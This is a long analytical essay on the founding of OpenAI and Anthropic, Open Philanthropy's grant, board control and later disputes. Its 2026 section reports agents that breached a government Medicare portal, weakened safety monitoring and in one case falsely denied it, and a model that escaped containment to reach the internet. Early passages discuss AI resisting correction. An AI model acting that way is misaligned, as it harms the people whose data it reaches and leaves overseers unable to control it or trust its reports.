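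Alexander accepted that openness has benefits if AI improves slowly and is easy to control, because sharing it then keeps any one group from gaining too much power. But he feared a *hard takeoff*, in which AI goes from feeble to far beyond human ability before anyone can react. He also feared that such an AI would not do what its makers meant and would resist correction, in which case it would hardly matter who owned it.

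Alexander considered the dangers the founders might have had in mind and found none bad enough to justify the risk. He argued that competitors and governments had dealt with ordinary monopolies before. A company's AI could overpower the United States only if it grew strong too fast for the government to respond, which is a hard takeoff. If an AI somehow stayed obedient through a hard takeoff, a malicious user would be dangerous, but that is a reason not to give everyone the research. Alexander admitted that the founders might know something he didn't. His gloomier guess was that careful people no longer expected to win a careful race, which made OpenAI look like "an act of desperation".

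The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* informed much of Alexander's argument, was more measured. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) judged that openness was mostly beneficial in the short term but that its later effects were complex.

Yudkowsky reacted more strongly. Years later, he told an interviewer, "I did my crying in 2015", which one listener took to refer to OpenAI's launch. He has also condemned the founding on Twitter. The interview remark is weaker evidence of foresight than Alexander's essay because he was looking back, while anyone can still compare the essay with what happened.

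### What the founders meant by "open"

At the launch Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that "any of the work that we do will be available to everyone", but he had already planned exceptions. In June he had written to Musk that they would keep discussing what to share and what to hold back. Three weeks before the launch he had proposed bylaws requiring OpenAI to get its board's consent before releasing any technology that might endanger humanity.

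In January 2016 an acquaintance sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay, and Musk forwarded it to his co-founders. Sutskever summarised the argument fairly and replied that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, "for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered "Yup".

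OpenAI (2024) used this exchange to defend itself against Musk's charge that it had abandoned openness. The exchange is good evidence against Musk, but in its main text OpenAI ended the quotation just before the words about recruitment. Those words are awkward for the company because they show that the founders saw openness partly as a way to attract researchers who believed in it.

The public could have learned of the qualification, but not of the motive. By early 2017 OpenAI's website mentioned future procedures for keeping some technology private, and in its Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, OpenAI said that safety concerns would probably reduce its publishing. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Musk's car company Tesla, gave Musk a different argument against openness: if OpenAI could not compete with Google but kept publishing, it might be making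 things worse by helping Google "for free".

Alexander's main warning has therefore hardly been tested at OpenAI, which stopped publishing the designs of its strongest models. There has also been no hard takeoff like the one he described, in which an AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January and has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, by 1 February. AI has instead improved over several years, during which its systems were useful and people mostly kept control of them. According to Alexander, that kind of slow progress suits OpenAI's original plan best. He was more accurate in fearing that competition for speed would crowd out other values, which can happen even if no one publishes anything.

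### What Open Philanthropy paid for

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $10 million a year for three years, without taking any shares. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and was to oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. According to *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), published by Open Philanthropy, OpenAI had first asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this larger proposal. It expected the money to do some good by itself, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership".

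Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to argue for alignment research and serious study of future policy problems. Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI broadly, and cited Alexander's essay among its sources. By the time of the grant, Open Philanthropy knew of no clear disagreement with OpenAI but expected some later.

Open Philanthropy explained the unusual size of the grant by considering a scenario in which AI able to transform the world arrived within 20 years. It thought OpenAI would then be fairly likely to be "an extraordinarily important organization", with far more influence than groups that worked only on risk. This was a good forecast, and not an obvious one. In December 2018 Musk put OpenAI's chance of mattering next to DeepMind and Google at "0%. Not 1%", unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. They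 did change, so Musk was not strictly wrong, but Open Philanthropy better anticipated what might happen.

Open Philanthropy relied heavily on its technical advisers in judging that OpenAI and DeepMind were the two laboratories most worth getting close to. Two of those advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were OpenAI researchers who shared a house with Karnofsky, and Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties, so readers can give its judgment less weight, but the judgment was still not independent. OpenAI's staff also reviewed Open Philanthropy's explanation of the grant before publication.

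### The promised review

Open Philanthropy said it would review the grant informally each year and in more depth at the end of the three years, when it would consider renewal. In the final review, it would ask whether OpenAI appeared to be "a significant positive force" for reducing the risks of advanced AI, "and/or" whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping OpenAI become one. The "and/or" made this test lenient, because the grant could pass if Open Philanthropy's board seat was useful, even if OpenAI itself was harmful.

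Open Philanthropy appears never to have published such a review, and its page about the grant still had none in 2025. Someone had searched its website and the Effective Altruism Forum, where people often discuss its grants, and then asked on the forum whether anyone had seen a review. The only reply did not point to one. Open Philanthropy may have reviewed the grant privately. It does not seem to have renewed it, which the person who asked took as a sign that OpenAI had failed the test. But by 2020 OpenAI was raising money from investors on a scale no charity could match, so another $30 million would have bought little influence whatever Open Philanthropy thought of the company.

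The closest thing to a public assessment is Karnofsky's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in early 2023. He agreed that faster progress in AI leaves less time to prepare, but did not accept that OpenAI had been a negative force, calling the question "highly debatable". He thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and cared more about the risks than the company that would probably have taken its place would have. He also judged the grant separately from the company, since much of the point had been for Open Philanthropy to take part in OpenAI's early decisions. One transcript garbles his conclusion with a stray "don't", and one reader took him to be very unsure, but the sentence makes sense only if he was calling the grant one of Open Philanthropy's better ones.

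Karnofsky's defence includes a specific counterfactual, which many verdicts on OpenAI lack. But he gave no example of a decision he had changed as a director, and the promised review should have included one.

### Would OpenAI have managed without the money?

Dustin Moskovitz, whose money funded the grant and whom Altman had wanted as one of the governors in 2015, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that there was "effectively 0%" chance that OpenAI would not have started up without the grant. He had reread some of the messages from around 2016 and discussed them with Karnofsky. He thought that without the grant OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner and so created its for-profit arm before 2019, though its first donors might have given more instead. He doubted that taking part had added to the acceleration of AI, and hoped that it had reduced it.

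The "0%" must be right, because OpenAI had existed for over a year when it received the grant. It is harder to tell whether the money sped OpenAI up. A critic in the discussion compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 percent chance of producing a result impressive enough to bring in big investors. OpenAI has said that its nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. If the total was about $135 million, including the grant, the odds of at least one success are:

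with the grant: 1 − 0.99^135 = 74 percent

without it: 1 − 0.99^105 = 65 percent

The odds per draw are invented, but the example shows that a grant can matter a lot to a laboratory that would have existed anyway.

The calculation also depends on nobody replacing the missing $30 million. One reply in the discussion was that OpenAI could in theory have drawn on the $1 billion its founders had promised. That promise was unreliable. Musk withheld his money in late 2017 while negotiating for control, and another donor, Reid Hoffman, covered salaries. But Hoffman's help suggests that OpenAI could find money when it needed to, which supports Moskovitz's view that the grant mostly affected the timing of the next round.

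Moskovitz remembers Altman being friendly and relaxed about the grant, with "no worries if not". If OpenAI hardly needed the money, the grant did little to speed up AI, but it also gave Open Philanthropy little to bargain with, which weakens the defence. Influence would have had to come from Karnofsky's vote and his powers of persuasion.

Another commenter imagined that the grant had made the AI race 0.001 percent faster and OpenAI 5 percent more focused on alignment, and called that an amazingly good trade. If powerful AI was ten years away, a 0.001 percent speedup would bring it about 53 minutes sooner. A sceptic replied that his instinct was to refuse the trade at 0.1 percent, or about three and a half days, but that a decent argument could change his mind. Neither commenter had evidence that the grant had made OpenAI 5 percent more focused on alignment.

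The grant's most important effect may not have come from the money. One defender of the grant estimated that people who joined OpenAI out of concern for the long-term future had brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years, much more than the estimates for ChatGPT alone. He did not think most of them had joined because of the grant. But some may have taken it as an endorsement, and even a small share of that speedup would be far more than 53 minutes. He still believed the grant had done good overall.

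### The for-profit arm

The founders began to plan a company within months of the grant. In 2017 they concluded that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, would cost billions of dollars. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. In September Brockman and Sutskever objected that he could end up with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". OpenAI had been started out of fear that one man at Google would control AI, and it had come close to giving Musk the same power. Brockman and Sutskever also told Altman that they could not fully trust his judgment, and asked whether AGI was really his main motivation.

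The talks failed, and Musk left the board in February 2018. According to a message to Musk from Shivon Zilis, an associate who reported to him on OpenAI, Altman said that Karnofsky was "irked" by the for-profit plan. Karnofsky had apparently suggested he might give much more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit, and Altman mentioned a figure of $100 million. This account is third-hand, and Karnofsky had made no firm commitment, but it is the best evidence in *OpenAI Email Archives* that Karnofsky used his position to push for something specific. OpenAI remained a nonprofit for another year and a half, though the quarrel with Musk explains that at least as well as Karnofsky's influence does.

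In March 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond the caps would belong to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board, whose eight directors included Karnofsky, kept control. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in the company, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

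This made the founding look better as an attempt to rival Google, since OpenAI could now raise large sums, but worse as an attempt to build AI free of commercial pressure. The board seat Karnofsky received with the grant became more valuable because it now carried partial control of a company that might become very large. But that control would matter little if investors and staff could force the board to back down.

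### ChatGPT and the dismissal of Altman

Karnofsky left the board in 2021, citing a possible conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped found Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. Some observers guessed that Karnofsky had recommended her.

After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, critics could connect the grant to a visible race. Supporters also found new evidence in July 2023, when OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far to alignment research over four years. One commenter wrote that the grant seemed to have been worthwhile. Another pointed out that computing power for training was growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have 311 times as much by 2027 (4.2^4), and the promised share would be less than 0.1 percent of it. The favourable verdict lasted less than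 a year, because OpenAI disbanded the team in charge of the work in May 2024.

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman. One forum commenter had a sense of doom about the decision, but also thought it might turn out to be one of the best ever made. A supporter of the original grant wrote that, as of 5:36 p.m. Pacific time on 18 November, "it still seems like a good bet". According to digidai's *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), 745 of the company's 770 employees threatened to resign, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and Adam D'Angelo was the only old director who stayed on the new board. An internal inquiry concluded in March 2024 that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

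This was the clearest test of whether the nonprofit's control would hold, and it did not hold. Critics of the grant took the board's failure as proof that Open Philanthropy had gained little, and added that the grant had made OpenAI look safer than it was. In 2022, someone asked Karnofsky whether OpenAI made people sign agreements not to criticise it. He answered that he didn't know and had not signed one. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had used such agreements with departing staff. Karnofsky was no longer a director when he answered, but his answer suggests that his years on the board gave him a limited view of the company.

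The best reply was that the outcome had been in doubt. Traders on prediction markets had thought there was a real chance that Altman would stay out, and if he had, the same critics would probably have called the board's influence decisive. This is a fair defence of the 2017 decision, because a funder can only buy a chance of influence, but it does not excuse losing the position afterwards. Another commenter observed that the board was roughly evenly balanced at the start of 2023 and had no safety-minded directors a year later. By then, though, the grant's contribution was very indirect. It had bought Karnofsky's seat, Karnofsky may have helped Toner onto the board, and Toner was one of four directors who voted to dismiss Altman.

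### The restructuring and the trial

In 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit, and replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. The foundation received about 26 percent of the company, a stake then worth roughly $130 billion, and promised $25 billion for health and for making society more resilient to AI.

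Suppose the caps had entitled investors and staff to the first $500 billion of OpenAI's value. If the company is worth $500 billion, the nonprofit would have had nothing under the old arrangement and has $130 billion under the new one. If the company is worth $4 trillion, the nonprofit would have had $3.5 trillion before and has about $1 trillion now. So the restructuring made the nonprofit better off if OpenAI is hugely successful without AI transforming the economy, and worse off if AI does transform it, which is the case the caps were designed for.

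The foundation has promised more than 800 times the amount of the 2017 grant, and much of the money could fund work on AI risk. Local News Matters reported that at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, Brockman cited the nonprofit's work on public health and "AI resilience" as evidence of OpenAI's commitment to its mission. But nobody can yet say how much good the spending will do. And if Moskovitz is right that Open Philanthropy bears no responsibility for OpenAI's existence, then it deserves no credit for the foundation's wealth either.

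Musk sued in 2024 over what he called the betrayal of a charity to which he had given $38 million. At the trial in spring 2026, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The trial therefore produced no public finding on whether OpenAI had abandoned its purpose. Musk had three years to bring the case, and the jury found that he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). He said he would appeal.

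The trial produced evidence but vindicated neither side's conduct. Atkins (2026), in *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'*, reported that Brockman had asked himself that question in his private journal days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. This suggests that at least one founder was thinking about personal gain, though he might also have believed in the mission. Musk was not well placed to complain about profit either, since before OpenAI launched he had suggested to Altman that an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside would probably be better.

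### OpenAI's conduct in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026. It paused the training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, OpenAI described its changes. Its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

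These steps count against the strongest version of Alexander's fear, that competition would make restraint impossible. But OpenAI paused in September because its own containment had failed, and the failures had already affected people outside the company. Fortune reported in October that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents, which are AI systems that act on their own. In June, one agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and according to the trade publication Information Age, the Australian government did not learn of it until September. In October, OpenAI described two further cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one of those agents then falsely denied it.

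On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for mishandling sensitive information. The Associated Press reported that the three disputed this and accused the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he had been told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, the outside testing organization. OpenAI said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. The three wrote that they feared the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement. If so, that undermines the most promising of the new measures, because a safety case is only as good as the evidence staff are willing to put into it.

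On balance, the events of 2026 make OpenAI look like a company that takes the danger seriously but cannot reliably contain its own systems. They do not settle whether founding it was a good bet, because that depends on what would have happened if Google had led alone. Google might have moved more slowly without a close competitor, or a less cautious company might have filled the gap, as Karnofsky supposed. The events are even weaker evidence about the grant, because by then the funder had not had a board seat for five years.

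### What a review in 2020 could have seen

Open Philanthropy's three-year grant ended in March 2020, a few months before OpenAI released GPT-3. A reviewer at that time could have confidently answered one of the funder's questions, because OpenAI was still among the leading laboratories. The evidence on safety would also have looked good. The team building RLHF had produced results, and OpenAI had held back the largest version of its GPT-2 language model for most of 2019 over fears of misuse. In its Charter, OpenAI had promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-minded project that came close to building AGI first. A nonprofit board controlled the company on paper. A fair-minded reviewer would probably have concluded that OpenAI was a positive force.

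That reviewer would have missed ChatGPT and the race that followed, as well as the departure later in 2020 of many of OpenAI's most safety-minded staff to found Anthropic. Those events now dominate the argument about OpenAI, and even the most diligent reviewer could not have assessed them in 2020.

A diligent reviewer could have answered the question about Karnofsky's influence. Karnofsky had been on the board for three years, so the reviewer could have listed the decisions he had tried to change, asked other directors what they would have done without him, and published whatever OpenAI allowed. Someone other than Karnofsky would have had to do this because he had ties to people at OpenAI. Memories were fresh then, whereas Moskovitz later had to rely on old messages and a conversation with Karnofsky, and was unsure what he could legally share.

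A reviewer could also have examined how much control the board had in practice. In 2019, staff became able to own stakes in the company, and Microsoft invested its first billion dollars. From then on, a reviewer could have asked what staff and investors would do if the directors dismissed the chief executive, and whether the directors could resist them for more than a few days, even though nobody could have predicted that 745 employees would threaten to resign.

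## The founding of Anthropic

Many of the people who left OpenAI around the end of 2020 had helped make it powerful. Dario Amodei ran its safety team and led the effort to scale up GPT-3. According to *What just happened?*, he worked on scaling partly because he thought better safety research needed more capable models, and partly to increase OpenAI's lead over China. In 2021 he founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and five other former colleagues.

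That May, Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million for research on large AI systems that are steerable, interpretable and robust. Its examples of the team's earlier research included papers on safety, but also GPT-3 and the scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it.

### What the founders were betting on

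The founders expected powerful AI to arrive whether or not careful people built it, and they saw several advantages in being among the builders. Some dangers may appear only in the most capable models, so researchers need such models to study them. A successful company might also lead its rivals to copy its safety practices, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". And governments would be more likely to listen to a company whose models were among the most capable.

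Anthropic could achieve some of these benefits without the others, but all of them require it to keep building more capable versions of the technology it calls dangerous. Dubach (2026) argues in *Two Anthropics*, an essay that draws on 25 hours of Amodei's interviews, that rivals have less reason to copy Anthropic as it becomes a serious competitor for their revenue. This is true of practices that would slow a rival down, which are the ones that matter most if AI is as dangerous as the founders believe. But a rival that loses customers to a more reliable product has more reason to copy whatever made it reliable.

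In its first paper, Anthropic wrote that capable language models had made it possible to work on alignment directly, and that "one needs a good excuse for not doing so". The paper described a general assistant meant to be helpful, honest and harmless. Richard Ngo objects in *What just happened?* that Anthropic was inventing an assistant in order to have something to make safe, rather than making an existing one safer. He finds it absurd to call building the predecessor of Claude a direct attack on alignment. His description of the work is fair, but it does not refute the founders, who had said from the start that they would build models in order to study them.

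### Early verdicts, mostly in money

The press was friendly. Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021) explained the problem of bias in language models, presented Anthropic as an attempt to fix it, and added that "Some big names are trusting them to do it". Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long funded safety work, led the first investment round. Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also invested.

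Anthropic raised another $580 million in 2022 to build the infrastructure for studying the safety of very large models. Most of it came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which bought about $500 million of nonvoting shares. But an investor can expect a company to make money without expecting it to benefit the world, so these sums are weak evidence of what anyone thought about safety.

Tallinn has since said that he hesitated to invest because it would signal approval, and that he discussed it at about that time with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about AI risk for many years, turned down a chance to invest because he did not want to endorse Anthropic's plans or have a financial reason to think well of them. Tallinn's hesitation and Dai's refusal are the closest things to considered verdicts from inside the field at the time, and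 both men described them publicly only years later.

The favourable verdicts of 2021 and 2022 are probably a biased sample of what people thought, because those who wanted jobs, grants or influence had reasons to keep their doubts private. Ngo found very few public discussions from before ChatGPT that questioned the safety community's support for the big AI companies. When he reread one of them in 2026, he found that he had voted strongly against it, probably because he had been afraid of alienating OpenAI.

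### What Anthropic had said about the frontier

Many early supporters believed that Anthropic would not push the frontier forward. Moskovitz reportedly thought this was an explicit policy, though the remark in which he said so has since been removed. Gwern Branwen discussed the subject at length with Amodei in late October 2022. He recalled coming away with the understanding that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for its own research, but would release only second-best ones and wait for somebody else to raise the standard.

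Anthropic's first two public models fitted that description. Claude 2 could read longer documents than its competitors but was clearly weaker than GPT-4. The pattern ended in March 2024 with Claude 3, which Anthropic presented as better than GPT-4 on many standard tests. Some employees later said that holding back had never been a commitment and might only have been the company's general aim at the time.

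The understanding therefore rests on people's memories of private conversations, which is poor documentation for something that influenced investors and recruits. Two listeners had the same impression, which makes a simple mishearing less likely, but Amodei may have been describing a plan rather than making a promise. In a leaked fundraising document from April 2023, Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch. This does not strictly contradict Branwen's account, because a company can lead in training while holding back its releases, but it is hard to see how a company could have paid for such a lead without eventually selling the results.

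Ngo complains that Amodei never stated the intention publicly. If he had, employees and outsiders could have asked him to explain the change when it came. Ngo writes that no employee has publicly resigned over it. One defence is that an all-out commercial race did not look inevitable in 2021, so the founders could have sincerely expected to hold back. That would excuse the original plan, but it does not explain why nobody announced the change.

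### The chatbot Anthropic kept back

Anthropic had a usable Claude chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Amodei said in an interview that the company held it back for fear of speeding up a race. A commenter under *What just happened?* cited the interview but wanted confirmation from someone with less at stake. Ngo accepts the story and calls the decision laudable.

At first the decision looked like good evidence that Anthropic would give up an advantage for safety. But its direct effect was limited, because OpenAI soon released ChatGPT. At most, the decision delayed the public race from when Claude was ready until ChatGPT's release, which was probably a matter of months.

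Once Anthropic was competing for the lead, some people who shared its aims began to regret its restraint. The commenter who wanted confirmation called the decision possibly one of the most consequential in the history of AI safety. If Anthropic had released its chatbot first, he wrote, his grandmother would probably be using Claude instead of ChatGPT. When someone asked how that would help solve alignment, he answered that politicians and the public would take Amodei more seriously, and that OpenAI would have less political power. Another commenter wished Claude had won the users who never try a second chatbot.

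It is hard to give Anthropic full credit both for holding Claude back in 2022 and for competing as hard as it does now. If a safety-minded company does the most good by leading, Anthropic gave up its best opportunity in 2022, and if speeding up the race does serious harm, its later conduct needs a strong defence. The two decisions are consistent if the release of ChatGPT changed the situation, since restraint achieves little after a race has begun. But in that case Anthropic's restraint lasts only until a competitor releases a model, and there will nearly always be a competitor willing to do so.

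### Accusations and replies

In 2025 a long essay accused Anthropic's early researchers of having been moderate accelerationists from the beginning. It argued that scaling up GPT and then starting a company that competed on capability each sped up AI so much that nothing the researchers did afterwards could compensate. The essay was openly one-sided and dismissed the value of the company's safety research in a few lines.

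Only the second of those charges is about the founding of Anthropic. GPT-3 would have existed whether or not its makers later left OpenAI, so any harm it did should count against their earlier work. Their work on GPT-3 may still be evidence about their judgment. Ngo uses it this way when he writes that Amodei's racing on behalf of OpenAI helped create the problem he now claims to be solving by racing on behalf of Anthropic.

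Ngo retracted one of his supporting examples after commenters disputed it. He had written that Amodei was unwilling to hold back even the scaling-laws paper, which alerted many academics to how capable language models might become. Commenters replied that OpenAI had held the paper back for about six months, and one had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei had opposed publishing it. Ngo was still puzzled that a paper could come out against the wishes of the team's leader.

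Tallinn replied to critics that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so without him Anthropic would probably have taken it from ordinary venture capitalists, perhaps at a better price. His investment also increased what he could give to safety work, especially if AI advances quickly, which is when the money is most needed. He granted that the criticism was fair and that his name might have helped with early recruiting. This is a reasonable defence of the investment, but not of the founding, which the critics were asking about. If Anthropic would have existed without him, its founders are mostly responsible for its effects.

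A verdict on Anthropic's founding depends on which company, if any, would have taken its place. One critic thought that without Anthropic, probably no start-up would have come close to OpenAI's level. In that case there would have been fewer competitors and perhaps a slower race, but OpenAI and Google would have kept more of the field's talent and influence.

An employee who had joined in 2021 replied to the 2025 essay that many of its facts were wrong and that it was too one-sided to deserve a full answer. He still thought Anthropic was an extraordinarily good way to help, but said that much of his evidence was not public. Sam Marks gave a fuller answer under *What just happened?*. He had found Anthropic's leaders generally reasonable and responsive to good arguments from safety staff, and added that if they had tricked him, they would probably trick other people too. But he thought that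 joining an AI company to gain political leverage inside it was now a weak plan, since employees will lose influence as AI takes over more of the research. He also thought that accelerating one's preferred company was very unlikely to be the best way to improve the world. This is a considerable concession from a team leader at Anthropic, since a large part of the staff works on accelerating the company.

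### Has Anthropic worsened alignment?

The most useful argument about the founding came in an exchange between Lukas and Tom, two commenters on Ngo's essay. Lukas pointed out that the people Ngo criticized had never denied that speeding up AI was bad. They thought other benefits could outweigh the harm, so Ngo could not show that they had failed by their own standards without estimating how large the harm was.

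Tom replied that they had originally claimed they would advance alignment faster than capabilities, which was more specific. He thought their credibility should suffer if they mostly advanced capabilities and then began to say that the real benefit was having safety-minded people in power. He expected that alignment would be in a better state at today's level of AI if everyone concerned about safety had refused to work on capabilities. Most of Anthropic's staff could have been working on alignment, but he guessed that 90 percent of them now worked on capabilities. There could also have been many more independent safety organizations, and larger safety teams at the other companies.

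He concluded that anyone who still thinks the founding was good is betting on Anthropic's "future good actions outweighing the way it's worsened alignment (at each capability level)". He guessed that the founders had something very different in mind.

The words in brackets matter because comparing alignment in 2026 with alignment in 2021 isn't very informative when the AI is also much more capable. Tom was asking how well people would understand a system of a given ability when they built it, in a world with Anthropic and in one without it. A company can produce a lot of safety research and still leave people with a worse understanding of the system when they build it, if the company speeds up the system's development enough.

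Lukas objected that saying people made something worse normally means worse than if they had done nothing, whereas Tom was comparing them with people who had put all their effort into safety. By that standard, Lukas wrote, one could accuse effective altruists of harming animals because some of them work on the long-term future instead.

A made-up example shows how both men could be right. Suppose that without Anthropic's people, the world would have 200 safety researchers and five years before AI reached some dangerous level. With Anthropic, it has 300 researchers and four years. If Anthropic's people had all worked on safety instead, it would have had 400 researchers and five years.

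| | Safety researchers | Years available | Researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without these people | 200 | 5 | 1,000 |
| With Anthropic | 300 | 4 | 1,200 |
| The same people working only on safety | 400 | 5 | 2,000 |

Anthropic comes out 200 researcher-years ahead on Lukas's comparison and 800 behind on Tom's. If it brought the danger two years closer instead of one, the middle figure would drop to 900, and Anthropic would be worse than nothing. The founders would reply that a year of research on frontier models is worth more than a year without them. Access to such models would have to make everyone's work two-thirds more productive to close the gap with the last row, which is possible, but nobody has measured it.

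Lukas thought the safety community as a whole had advanced alignment more than capabilities, and Tom agreed that it was implausible to say the community had done worse than nothing. Lukas was much less sure about Anthropic. He thought its founders had probably claimed to be advancing alignment overall but might so far have done the opposite, particularly if they drew people away from safety work. He expected that a critique of Anthropic alone would be more likely to convince him.

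Lukas suspected that "we're ethical and you should empower us" had always been part of the founders' pitch, but he thought their aim had changed from having safety-minded people in the room to having them win. Tom called this shift an amber flag. He found it more suspicious for people to change their goal to empowering themselves than to change it from, say, farm animals to pandemics. That seems right. Changing a plan is not in itself evidence of bad faith, but repeated changes that give the planners more power deserve more scrutiny than changes that give them less.

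### Did rivals copy Anthropic?

The published safety framework is the best candidate for a practice that spread from Anthropic to other companies. In September 2023, Anthropic announced its responsible scaling policy, which ties stronger safeguards to the results of tests for dangerous abilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published frameworks with a similar structure.

Dubach warns that the companies may have developed these policies in parallel under the same regulatory pressure. The timing partly supports him. The British government asked the leading companies to set out such policies before its AI safety summit in November 2023, and a company asked to do this does not need a rival's example. But Anthropic's policy staff had been promoting the idea to British and American officials. If the officials took it from them, Anthropic was partly responsible for the regulatory pressure that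 spread the policies. The bet would then have succeeded through governments, without depending on competition for customers.

A stricter test would use a practice that costs money and that no government has asked for. If rivals adopted it soon after Anthropic did, and companies outside Anthropic's market did not, it would be hard to explain the adoption by anything but competition. The frameworks don't meet these conditions because they were cheap to publish and governments wanted them.

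Companies can also copy each other in weakening safety commitments. Dubach cites a report in Time that Anthropic replaced its main safety pledge in early 2026 with a non-binding framework, which it said "can and will change". This gave any rival that had been following Anthropic an example of how to loosen a commitment. Dubach proposes comparing how fast safety practices and new capabilities spread between companies. He thought the evidence up to May 2026 suggested that capabilities were spreading faster.

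### A say when decisions matter

In 2026 Anthropic showed that it would accept serious consequences to keep one of its limits. Its terms banned the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons. The US Department of Defense, under Pete Hegseth, wanted to renegotiate those terms, and Anthropic refused. The department then designated the company a "supply-chain risk". On 26 March a federal judge granted a preliminary injunction, which restricts the government's conduct while the case continues. She called the government's action "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", as Dubach reports, and found that it had violated due process.

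Even Ngo lists Anthropic's stand against the Trump administration among the few clear examples of people in the field standing up to power. The stand is better evidence than a published principle because the company had something to lose. A less careful supplier might have agreed, and if so, it mattered that Anthropic held the contract.

Still, refusing a customer is different from slowing down. The dispute was over what other people might do with Claude, whereas the fear that led to Anthropic's founding was mainly about what AI might do by itself. The dispute also shows the limits of the influence the founders hoped for. Being at the frontier got Anthropic into the negotiation, but the government did not defer to Anthropic's judgment, and the company had to go to court.

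Anthropic's lobbying is evidence for the opposite view. In 2024 it pressed California to weaken a proposed AI safety law, SB 1047, so that the state would have less power to act before a company had caused serious harm. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already in Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, outside evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic called that wording imprecise and said it would rewrite it.

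This is awkward for Anthropic because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly opposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in June 2025. The positions can be reconciled, since Amodei objected to removing state rules without federal replacements. Anthropic may also have thought that only a weak law could pass. But the draft would have limited the government's power over Anthropic itself, and the founders' argument depends on the company using its influence well in such cases. The military dispute is good evidence that Anthropic will resist pressure to drop a limit it has chosen, but the draft bill is evidence that it is less willing to accept limits that others could enforce.

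### When could the bet fail?

People who defend the founding of Anthropic by pointing to what the company will do later can always postpone judgment. If Anthropic has not yet slowed down, they can say the decisive moment has not come. If it releases a more dangerous model, they can say it needs that model in order to have influence when the moment comes. The reply may be true each time, but if they give it every year, no evidence can count against their claim.

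A defender can avoid this by giving a probability and a date. Suppose she gives Anthropic a 20 percent chance each year of doing something that clearly makes AI development safer and that a replacement company would not have done. If she is right, the chance of three years without such an act is 51 percent (0.8³), so a gap of that length would be unremarkable. The chance of ten such years is only 11 percent, so by then she should be much less confident. Each year of competition at the frontier may also add to the harm that the future act has to outweigh.

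Some employees have begun to say what would count as failure. The one who joined in 2021 listed conditions under which he would resign. They include a severe or wilful violation of the responsible scaling policy, misleading the public about it, and abolishing, without a good replacement, the trust that can appoint a majority of Anthropic's board. Conditions like these are much better than a general promise to leave if things go wrong. But another commenter asked him why the later rewriting of the policy did not count as a violation. If the company can change a rule by following its own procedure, it can abandon the rule's purpose without breaking the rule.

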